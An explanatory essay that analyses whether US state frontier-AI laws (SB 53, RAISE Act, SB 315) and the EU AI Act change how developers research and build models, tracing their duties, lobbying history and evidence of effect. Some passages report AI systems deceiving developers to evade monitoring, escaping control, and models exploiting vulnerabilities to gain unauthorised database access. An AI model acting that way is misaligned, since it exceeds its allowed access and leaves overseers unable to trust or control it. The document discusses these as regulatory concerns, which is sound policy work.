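# Whether Legal Duties on Frontier AI Developers Are Changing How AI Is Researched and Built

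## What the laws require and what it would mean for them to shape research

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Until 2025, they addressed the dangers of those models in the United States largely through voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes as the first enforceable American rules for such systems. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union had already regulated the same class of models in its AI Act of 2024.

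The state laws impose three kinds of duties. Transparency duties require a developer to publish or hand over information about its models and how it manages their risks. Incident reporting duties require it to notify a public authority when certain things go wrong. Whistleblower protection, which New York left out, bars it from silencing or punishing staff who raise concerns. A substantive rule would go further and require or forbid a practice or a result. It might, for instance, bar the release of any model that fails a given test, which none of the three states does.

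California's legislators deliberately wrote SB 53 to let companies design their own risk management, while requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it and giving public bodies some power to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules and lawmakers who wait may leave the public exposed. On this account, the law mainly produces information for later policy, and any change in how developers do their research would be partly a by-product. Some people think the duties are changing how developers build AI, some think they record what developers already did, and some think they hold research back.

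### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* notes. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward), so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run has ended. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings put their number at five to eight, and according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the group could grow quickly by 2030.

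The duties concern catastrophic risk, defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes bias, small-scale fraud, and harm to individual users.

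The central document is the frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must write, publish on its website and review at least once a year. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews that decision and those safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. Other topics include the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of outside evaluators, the response to incidents, and internal governance. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law does not prescribe the approach, and no official has to approve it.

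The framework has more force than an ordinary disclosure because the developer must "comply with" what it has written, and failing to do so is a violation that carries a penalty. The state can therefore enforce a rule that the developer wrote itself. The developer can also rewrite the rule, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

By the time it releases a model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that developers commonly publish at release, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets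 and security-sensitive material, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents are of four sorts:

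- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last can arise without anyone coming to harm, and it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

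Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must also send the same office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the company's use of its own model, including for AI research. This wording requires a company to pass on the assessments it makes, but any duty to make them comes from what the company has promised in its framework. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports, and both are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, but it has no such duty for the internal-use summaries.

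SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting serious dangers or violations. It requires large frontier developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the publishing and reporting duties, and may sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company in the large category, a fine for one violation would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face this fine.

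### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, including both thresholds and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The table shows where the three laws differ.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
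| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Filing needed to develop or deploy | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

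New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has changed since it was first signed, so any description of it needs a date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with one close to California's. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

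New York's act still differs from California's in some ways. The law firm Davis Polk points to its shorter reporting deadline, its lack of whistleblower protection and the power it gives a state body to make rules. The rulemaking power may matter most over time, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements without returning to the legislature. The act also requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, which is somewhat stricter wording than California's. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

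New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not include anything about the model. Unlike a safety licence, the requirement gives the office no stated power to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous.

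Illinois has the same filing rule and also requires independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, calls the audit requirement a first for a state AI law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year, have no financial interest in that auditor, and give it unredacted documents. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and reports on whether it has substantially complied with the act's transparency section, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could therefore find that a company fully complied with a weak framework. The audit duty begins in 2028, so there is no evidence from these audits yet.

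*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The EU's compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and regulators can designate smaller models directly. The risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and the harms include disruption of infrastructure and environmental damage. The Act requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate the risks, which is nearer to a substantive rule than California's duty to describe an approach and follow it. A Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show compliance, gives the details, including deadlines for incident reports that vary with severity.

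How much of this becomes public is less clear. According to Brookings, developers post their frameworks publicly in California but submit them privately to regulators in Europe. CSIS says all the regimes it compared include publication, at least in redacted or summary form. Both accounts can be right if regulators see the whole document and the public sees part of it.

In early December 2026, the duties in force are California's and the EU's. Under the timetable in the AI Act as adopted, the obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026. New York's act and most of Illinois's start on 1 January 2027. California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The state laws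 may also be short-lived. KPMG notes that an executive order of December 2025 set out to curb state AI laws that the federal government considers onerous. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state laws on model development for three years, though no member of Congress has formally introduced it.

### Where the duties fall in the making of a model

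A frontier model begins in research, where staff try out new architectures, data and training methods, mostly in experiments far smaller than the final run. SB 53 imposes almost no duties at this stage. It does not prohibit any line of research or require developers to disclose their methods. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed safety obligations before initial training began, but Newsom vetoed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists those obligations among the provisions that legislators dropped.

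A company legally becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. It doesn't need permission, and in California it doesn't have to notify anyone. From this point, mainly the security part of the framework applies, since a partly trained model already has weights worth stealing. In New York and Illinois, a large developer will need to have its disclosure statement on file by this stage.

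During testing, a company must follow its own framework. If the framework promises a particular test for whether a model can help with biological weapons, the company must run that test. The law doesn't specify any tests or passing scores. Giving outside evaluators access to a model doesn't count as deploying it, so they can examine it for months before a release report is due.

Many developers use a new model internally before releasing it to the public. The duties come closest to research at this stage, because internal use includes writing code and running experiments for the next model. Two of the framework's ten topics apply directly: the review before extensive internal use, and the management of risks such as a model circumventing oversight. Developers also send the Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries from this stage, and the state's incident form must record whether internal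 use was involved. Of these documents, outsiders can read only the framework.

Developers face the most demanding requirements when they release a model. They must publish a transparency report and summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and their frameworks must already explain how they weigh them in deciding whether to deploy.

The laws do not require developers to publish papers or share techniques. But they bar frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which could affect what researchers write. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, so a careful paper that turns out to be wrong should be protected. A cautious company lawyer might still want to review it before publication.

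Most of the duties therefore apply after developers have chosen the architecture, data and training method. They can change those earlier choices only if developers anticipate them. A team that knows it must publish the results of a test in six months may run the test sooner, or train the model differently so that the results look better.

### What would count as shaping research

"Shaping" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Economists who study technology distinguish the rate of innovation, which is how much new technology appears, from its direction, which is the kinds of technology people pursue. In AI, the rate includes how many models appear, how soon, and how much more capable they are. If a developer moved a tenth of its computing power from making models more capable to making them easier to monitor, the direction of its work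 would have changed even if the total stayed the same.

A law can also change how a company organises research, including who must approve a model before internal use, the order in which tests happen, which outsiders get access and where the work takes place. SB 53 applies most clearly to organisation, because it requires a framework to cover governance, review and the use of third parties. Organisational change may later affect the rate or direction of research, but it need not, since a company can add a review meeting and still build what it had planned.

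All three differ from a change in documents. A company can publish a longer system card or a framework with ten headings without any researcher running a different experiment. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation displays formal rules that its daily work does not follow. SB 53 makes decoupling riskier, because departing from the framework is a violation, but an outsider who reads only the framework cannot tell whether the company follows it. Better evidence would be a delayed release, a test that the company would otherwise have skipped, a change in staffing or budgets, or a safeguard installed before internal use began.

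Even a real change in the work may have another cause. To credit the law, one has to compare what developers did with what they would have done without it. For example, the presence of safety frameworks on the large developers' websites in 2026 is no evidence that SB 53 had an effect, because the California Legislature recorded in the act's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing them. The Legislature's complaint was that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. If one of those companies began covering a topic only once the law required it, that might be evidence of an effect.

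Comparing practice before and after the laws can miss some of their effects. Voluntary practices can lapse, and CSIS describes a political climate that had turned away from safety by the time these laws passed. If some developers would otherwise have dropped their frameworks, a law that kept them in place had an effect, even though nothing visible changed. The earlier practice was also not wholly independent of legislation. CSIS describes governments and companies as evolving together, and notes that Anthropic published a transparency proposal meant to inform the debates over the state bills. Companies may have adopted some voluntary practices to prepare for rules they expected, or to influence those rules.

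Other pressures on developers arose in the same months. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began to consider government review of the most capable systems. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then agreed with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluations before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had. A developer that tested its models more thoroughly in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier may have been responding to SB 53, to federal pressure, or to new capabilities in its own models.

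The usual remedy, comparing firms under a law with similar firms outside it, works poorly here. Only a handful of companies are covered, most of them operate in California, and companies below the thresholds differ from them in size and in what their models can do. The staggered dates in New York and Illinois are only limited help because those acts will largely cover companies already subject to SB 53. Comparisons within a single company are more promising, either between topics the law names and topics it doesn't, or between conduct just before and just after a duty began.

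## The case that the duties change how AI is developed

Many of the people who expect SB 53 to change AI development helped shape it. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on frontier models. The group reported in June 2025, and within weeks Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, expanded SB 53 to follow its recommendations. The Carnegie report of November 2026 advised California on carrying out the law. Cuéllar and the lead writer Scott Singer worked on both reports, so the two are better read as one developing argument than as independent endorsements. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which supported the bill.

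In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) propose an approach they call "trust but verify". They argue that the state should draw on developers' expertise, because developers know more than anyone else about their own models, but should also make sure that outsiders can check developers' claims. They cite tobacco and oil companies that publicly disputed harms their own research had confirmed, though they do not attribute the same motives to AI developers.

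In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener presented his bill as a way to write voluntary commitments into law and create "a level playing field". The full case involves five mechanisms, any of which could work or fail without the others.

### A promise the state can enforce

In California, a large developer that skips a safety test it promised to run now breaks the law, whereas before it risked mainly embarrassment.

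This matters most when a promise becomes expensive to keep. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, reproduces a letter in which Anthropic warned that without the bill, competition could push developers to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. If Anthropic was right, the law could have a large effect by preventing cutbacks, even if no company does anything new. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, because it already published such disclosures and rivals that disclosed less would bear more of the cost. Its reasoning is still plausible, since a company that expects its competitors to cut testing has a reason to cut its own. But SB 53 only partly reduces this pressure, because a rival that promises less has less to comply with.

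If making promises enforceable changes what companies do, we should eventually see a company postpone a release, or limit its internal use of a model, to finish a step in its framework. We should also see companies keep specific commitments in new versions of their frameworks, even after those commitments become inconvenient. But the law might instead lead companies to replace numbers and deadlines with vaguer wording, an effect its supporters did not want.

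The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that somebody will notice when a developer breaks a promise. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state must rely on press reports, tips from staff and the Attorney General's own suspicions. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030 and set a maximum penalty of $10 million, but legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million.

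### An assessment that someone has to carry out

A large developer must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, which gives it a reason to carry them out. Misleading statements are also banned, so a company that says its model offers little help to a weapon-maker may have to show that the statement was reasonable, most obviously with a dated test result. Company lawyers may therefore support evaluators who ask for more time and computing power.

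The number of extra tests this produces depends on how many the company would have run anyway. The working group cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The average score was 47% for disclosures about risks and 31% for those about safeguards. A low score could mean that a company had not done the work, or only that it had not published it.

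The working group also reassured industry that disclosure would cost companies little, because they already produced much of the information for their own use. But where the information already exists, the duty makes existing tests public and prompts few new ones, which weakens the hope that disclosure will lead to more testing.

The effect should therefore be largest at the developers that tested least, and on subjects that few developers covered before the law named them, such as a model evading oversight during internal use. New tests at those developers or on those subjects would support the argument, while longer system cards that report the same tests as before would count against it.

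### Comparison by outsiders

Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top" once companies disclose their safety practices and outsiders verify them, because developers that fall short will stand out. Rivals can copy a good method or advertise a better one, investors can ask why a company omits a test that its competitors run, and researchers can publish rankings. The working group adds that careful companies could reduce their exposure to lawsuits, while those with suspect practices would be the most vulnerable to them.

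We should then see developers adopt a test or safeguard soon after a competitor describes it, and customers or investors make particular practices a condition of doing business. We should also see companies that rank badly change their procedures as well as their documents.

None of this can happen unless the disclosures are comparable, and SB 53 does not prescribe common tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that developers' model cards differ so much in detail that they can mislead readers about which models are safer. The company that looks hardest for dangerous capabilities may publish the most alarming results. The working group itself described evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc".

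SB 53 also does less to support outside verification than the working group wanted. The group reported that developers' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, and it favoured legal protection for outside evaluators. The law contains no such protection, so researchers can compare what companies write more easily than they can check whether it is true. Comparison can also lower standards, because a developer that sees a competitor publish a weaker threshold without consequences may relax its own.

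### Staff who can report a breach

Whistleblower protection could change behaviour even if nobody used it, because a manager tempted to leave a bad result out of a system card has to consider that someone on the team may tell the Attorney General.

Many existing whistleblower protections cover reports of lawbreaking. The working group had identified a gap in them, because a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not have broken any law. SB 53 narrows the gap by making it a violation for a large developer to breach its own framework. The law also makes retaliation harder to defend in court. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Every quarter, a large developer must share reports from its anonymous internal channel with its officers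 and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

If the threat of exposure works, published results should match internal ones more closely, and concerns should reach directors sooner. The number of reports will be harder to interpret, because a low number could mean that little is going wrong or that staff are afraid to speak up. The Attorney General's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will have this problem.

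The most doubtful assumption is that the law protects the people who are likely to see a problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (San Francisco Public Press), criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The new protections cover only staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors, who can include auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses).

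The word "illusion" is too strong for reports of violations, because the act leaves in place the general California law that protects other employees who report them. The criticism is stronger for contractors, and for an engineer outside the safety teams who sees a serious danger that breaks no rule.

### Evidence for the next law

In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and co-authors emphasize most what governments will learn. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be the last. On their account, companies disclose evidence, officials check it, and legislators use it to write better rules, which then change development more directly. The working group had made a similar case for incident reporting, which can reveal new kinds of harm without regulators having to list them in advance.

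The clearest sign of success would be a later law that responds to a pattern in the filings, or a revised definition that officials justify by citing them. California is already considering stronger measures. Moses describes a September 2026 order in which Newsom sought recommendations on mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. This is weak evidence that filings lead to new rules, because the state's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027 and officials may have been reacting to publicly known events.

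The filings may also contain too little to learn from. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) note that the bar for reporting an incident is much higher than in earlier drafts of the bill. They say that models have exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such an intrusion would not by itself count as a critical safety incident under SB 53.

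The reporting deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models less may have less to report. The working group warned that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse vaccine reactions. It thought reporting worked better where companies and regulators both wanted to deal with the risk, or where companies had some incentive to report.

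### One release, with and without the duties

A hypothetical company has $600 million in annual revenue and a six-person team that tests whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The company promises in its framework that the team will test the final version of every model, with outside biologists, before release. In April the team tests a new model and finds it below the company's danger threshold. In May engineers train the model further, and it becomes noticeably better at planning laboratory work. Repeating the test would take five weeks, but the release is two weeks away.

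Suppose first that the framework is voluntary. A product manager proposes to keep the release date and publish the April results. The team leader objects that those results describe a different model. The executives may agree with the team leader and delay the release. If they don't, they can publish the April results, say nothing about the later training, and reword the framework afterwards. An employee who went to a regulator might lose their job for reporting conduct that broke no law.

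Under SB 53, the team leader can tell the executives that skipping the test would be a violation, and that presenting the April results as the released model's could be another. A member of the team could report either act to the Attorney General, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. The company could still meet its release date with the April version.

The executives would have other options. They could drop the promise from the framework before release. The law gives them 30 days to publish the change and their reasons, and the model would already be public by then. They could also break the promise and accept the risk. The maximum fine for one violation is 2% of this company's monthly revenue, and a three-week delay might well cost more. The fine would deter them mainly in combination with a public lawsuit and the chance that a colleague would report them.

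The larger effect might come with the next model. After nearly missing a release date, the company might book the biologists in advance and require the team's approval for late training. The law would then have changed how the company organises research. If researchers also began removing dangerous biological material from the training data to make the model more likely to pass, the law would have changed the direction of research as well.

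### Whether information can compel anyone

A company can disclose a great deal and change nothing, a criticism the working group discussed as "transparency washing". The group replied that public information allows journalists, researchers and governments to act together, especially if there are clear standards and a plan for using what companies disclose. It also accepted that transparency is often not enough without verification.

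SB 53's supporters answer more directly that the law requires companies to do more than provide information. If the imagined company announced that it had skipped the test, its release would still be unlawful because the company would have broken its own framework. To comply, it would have to run the test, withhold the retrained model or publicly abandon its promise to test.

How much the law requires therefore depends on what each company has written. A promise to consider appropriate testing is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test the final version with outside biologists. SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, so a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to prefer the vaguer promise. New York's requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they handle each topic may limit such vagueness from 2027.

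The objection is hardest to answer for developers' internal use of their models. Developers send their summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, so investors, rivals and outside researchers cannot respond to them. The act expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature and the Governor, but it has no equivalent provision for internal-use summaries. A summary that describes a serious risk does not oblige the company to reduce that risk unless the company's framework contains a specific commitment about internal use.

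## The case that the laws record what developers already did

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly on the ground that it required little that was new. In the letter that warned of cutbacks, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the company also wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches.

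Taken at face value, the letter suggests that developers have mainly influenced the law, rather than the reverse. Developers invented the safety framework, legislators copied it into statute, and industry opposition led legislators to drop most of the requirements that went further. If so, developers would comply with the law mostly by carrying on as before.

### Safety frameworks before the laws

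Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety policy that no statute required. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and promised stronger safeguards at each one. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed to be open about their internal governance and the role of outside evaluators. Most of the ten topics in SB 53 have a counterpart in these commitments. The clearest addition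 in SB 53 is developers' internal use of their own models.

On one point, the companies had promised more than SB 53 requires. The Seoul signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and SB 53 has no such rule.

Governments also influenced this history. The White House obtained a first set of voluntary commitments in July 2023, and the British government asked companies to publish safety policies before its summit that November. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, so only the first two frameworks clearly came before any California bill on the subject. Not every signatory kept to the Seoul timetable. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version that August, when SB 53 was close to passing.

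### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have gone well beyond the voluntary frameworks. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. The bill would also have required outside audits and forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Operators of computing clusters would have had to check whether customers intended to train a covered model.

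OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that Congress should handle the matter. Senator Wiener's office replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the company had not criticised any provision and had "repeatedly committed" to the safety evaluations at the bill's core. Eight members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

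Newsom wrote in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted", but he objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models doing basic tasks, while smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis. His stated reasons partly overlapped with the industry's.

Readers can follow the requirements from one bill to the next in two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from July and September 2025.

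| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Disclose whether it exists | No duty |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Explain the decision to release | Summarise the risk assessments and results |
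| Risk from internal use | Use forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Publish any assessments | Send summaries to the state in confidence |
| Who can change which developers or models the law covers | A state board | The Attorney General | The Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

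SB 1047's largest penalties would have applied only when a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Even so, the developer of a model with $100 million in computing costs could have faced a first fine of up to $10 million.

The September amendments also changed less visible wording. The July text required a developer to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail" and say how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. The final act instead requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. Any theft of model weights was reportable under the July text, but under the final act it is reportable only if it results in death or injury. Legislators also dropped a duty to disclose how long outside evaluators had access to a model and what restrictions the developer had placed on them.

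The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the changes to lobbying by the technology industry. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that OpenAI had reportedly hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic links over the previous year. Two political spending groups had also just launched, one run by Meta and the other backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. These sources don't establish who obtained which amendment, but the committee's explanation leaves little doubt that opposition shaped the final bill.

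Supporters also influenced the text. When the committee added a revenue threshold, it chose $100 million, a figure it took from Anthropic's transparency proposal. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million.

Still, the industry failed to get much of what it wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and for duties based on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue. They also objected to the quarterly summaries on internal use. The final act met none of these requests.

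In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), also asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Either would have let OpenAI satisfy California's rules through commitments it had already made. Legislators agreed only to let the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules at least as strict as California's.

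They also strengthened two provisions, even as most of the bill got weaker. They lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish their safety documents, and the final text adds "comply with", which makes it more explicit that developers' promises are enforceable.

New York's bill changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, as ARI noted when it recommended the bill over SB 53. The amended act that Hochul signed in 2026 follows California's disclosure model.

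### What decoupling would look like

Another argument is that the law would change little even if developers' practices fell short of their frameworks. ARI points out that under SB 53 a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The California Legislature declared in the act that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the act sets no standard for what a developer must promise in its framework.

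In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the paper that gave the idea of decoupling its usual form, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how it arises. They argued that organisations adopt plans, departments and procedures that nobody has shown to improve their work, because governments, funders and the public expect a proper organisation to have them, and give legitimacy and money to those that do.

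When the expected procedures are expensive or fit the work badly, an organisation can keep them on paper while its staff work in other ways. Meyer and Rowan thought managers protected this arrangement by keeping goals vague, leaving technical matters to professionals and avoiding close inspection. People inside and outside the organisation rarely challenge it, because they assume everyone is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan also observed that powerful organisations, such as carmakers, try to build their own procedures into public rules.

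They expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to measure, as in schools. By this reasoning, decoupling should be more common in a developer's safety work than in its capabilities work. Researchers learn within days whether a change to training has raised a model's scores, and customers notice soon after release. But if no catastrophe occurs, nobody can easily tell whether the safety framework prevented one or was never needed.

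If frontier AI frameworks are disconnected from research, we would expect their headings and vocabulary to become more alike once the law lists ten topics, while the tests that companies run remain as different as before. Companies would revise the frameworks when an annual review is due, and seldom because a researcher has found something. The frameworks would contain more promises that a committee will consider a risk than promises to stop at a stated result. Companies would also resist letting anyone compare the frameworks with their work, and the removal of audits from SB 53 made it easier for them to resist.

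The law is redundant for a company whose staff did everything in its framework before 2026 and still do, whereas a decoupled company has a framework that does not accurately describe what its staff do. Research stays the same in both cases, but dated records from before the law can establish redundancy, while only someone with access to the company's work can establish decoupling.

Meyer and Rowan's paper presents a theory based largely on schools and other public services, so it offers a prediction about AI companies but no evidence. Large developers can also now be penalised for departing from their own plans, while most of the organisations Meyer and Rowan had in mind could not.

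The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that organisations often follow their policies faithfully without achieving what the policies are for. Enforcement would not solve this problem, because a developer that ran every test it promised would be complying with SB 53 even if none of the tests could detect the danger in question.

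### When codifying a practice still matters

A law that copies existing practice can still affect research if it stops developers from abandoning that practice, as Anthropic warned they might, or applies to a developer that never adopted it. Anthropic's warning is testable because the law covers only some of what developers do. If commercial pressure increases and companies drop safety work that no law or framework mentions but keep doing what they have promised, that would suggest the law is preventing them from dropping the promised work. The law would look redundant if they kept both kinds of work, and too weak to matter if they dropped both and rewrote their frameworks as they went. The draft federal bill that would override state laws could provide another test, although developers that signed the EU's code would still have commitments in Europe.

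The legal publication Lawfare argues that SB 53 reaches developers that had not followed good practice by compelling them to disclose information. It names xAI, which had been criticized for opaque safety testing. If xAI or another late adopter ran a test on a topic named in SB 53 for the first time around January 2026, that would be evidence for this argument. xAI's final framework is ambiguous evidence because the company had recently signed the safety chapter of the EU's code when it published the framework.

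Companies that cross the thresholds in future may provide better evidence of the laws' effect. Many of them will never have signed the Seoul commitments, so there will be less reason to think they would have published a framework without the laws.

Companies had little reason to fight SB 53 if it only recorded what they already did, so the industry's opposition is some evidence that it did more. But some of the trade groups' complaints concerned legal costs, such as a $1 million fine for what they called a possible paperwork error, and a company could fear those without changing its research at all. The opposition to SB 1047 is harder to explain this way. OpenAI opposed a duty to carry out evaluations it had already promised, which suggests that it wanted to remain free to stop them, though it may also have feared the bill's liability provisions or a patchwork of state laws.

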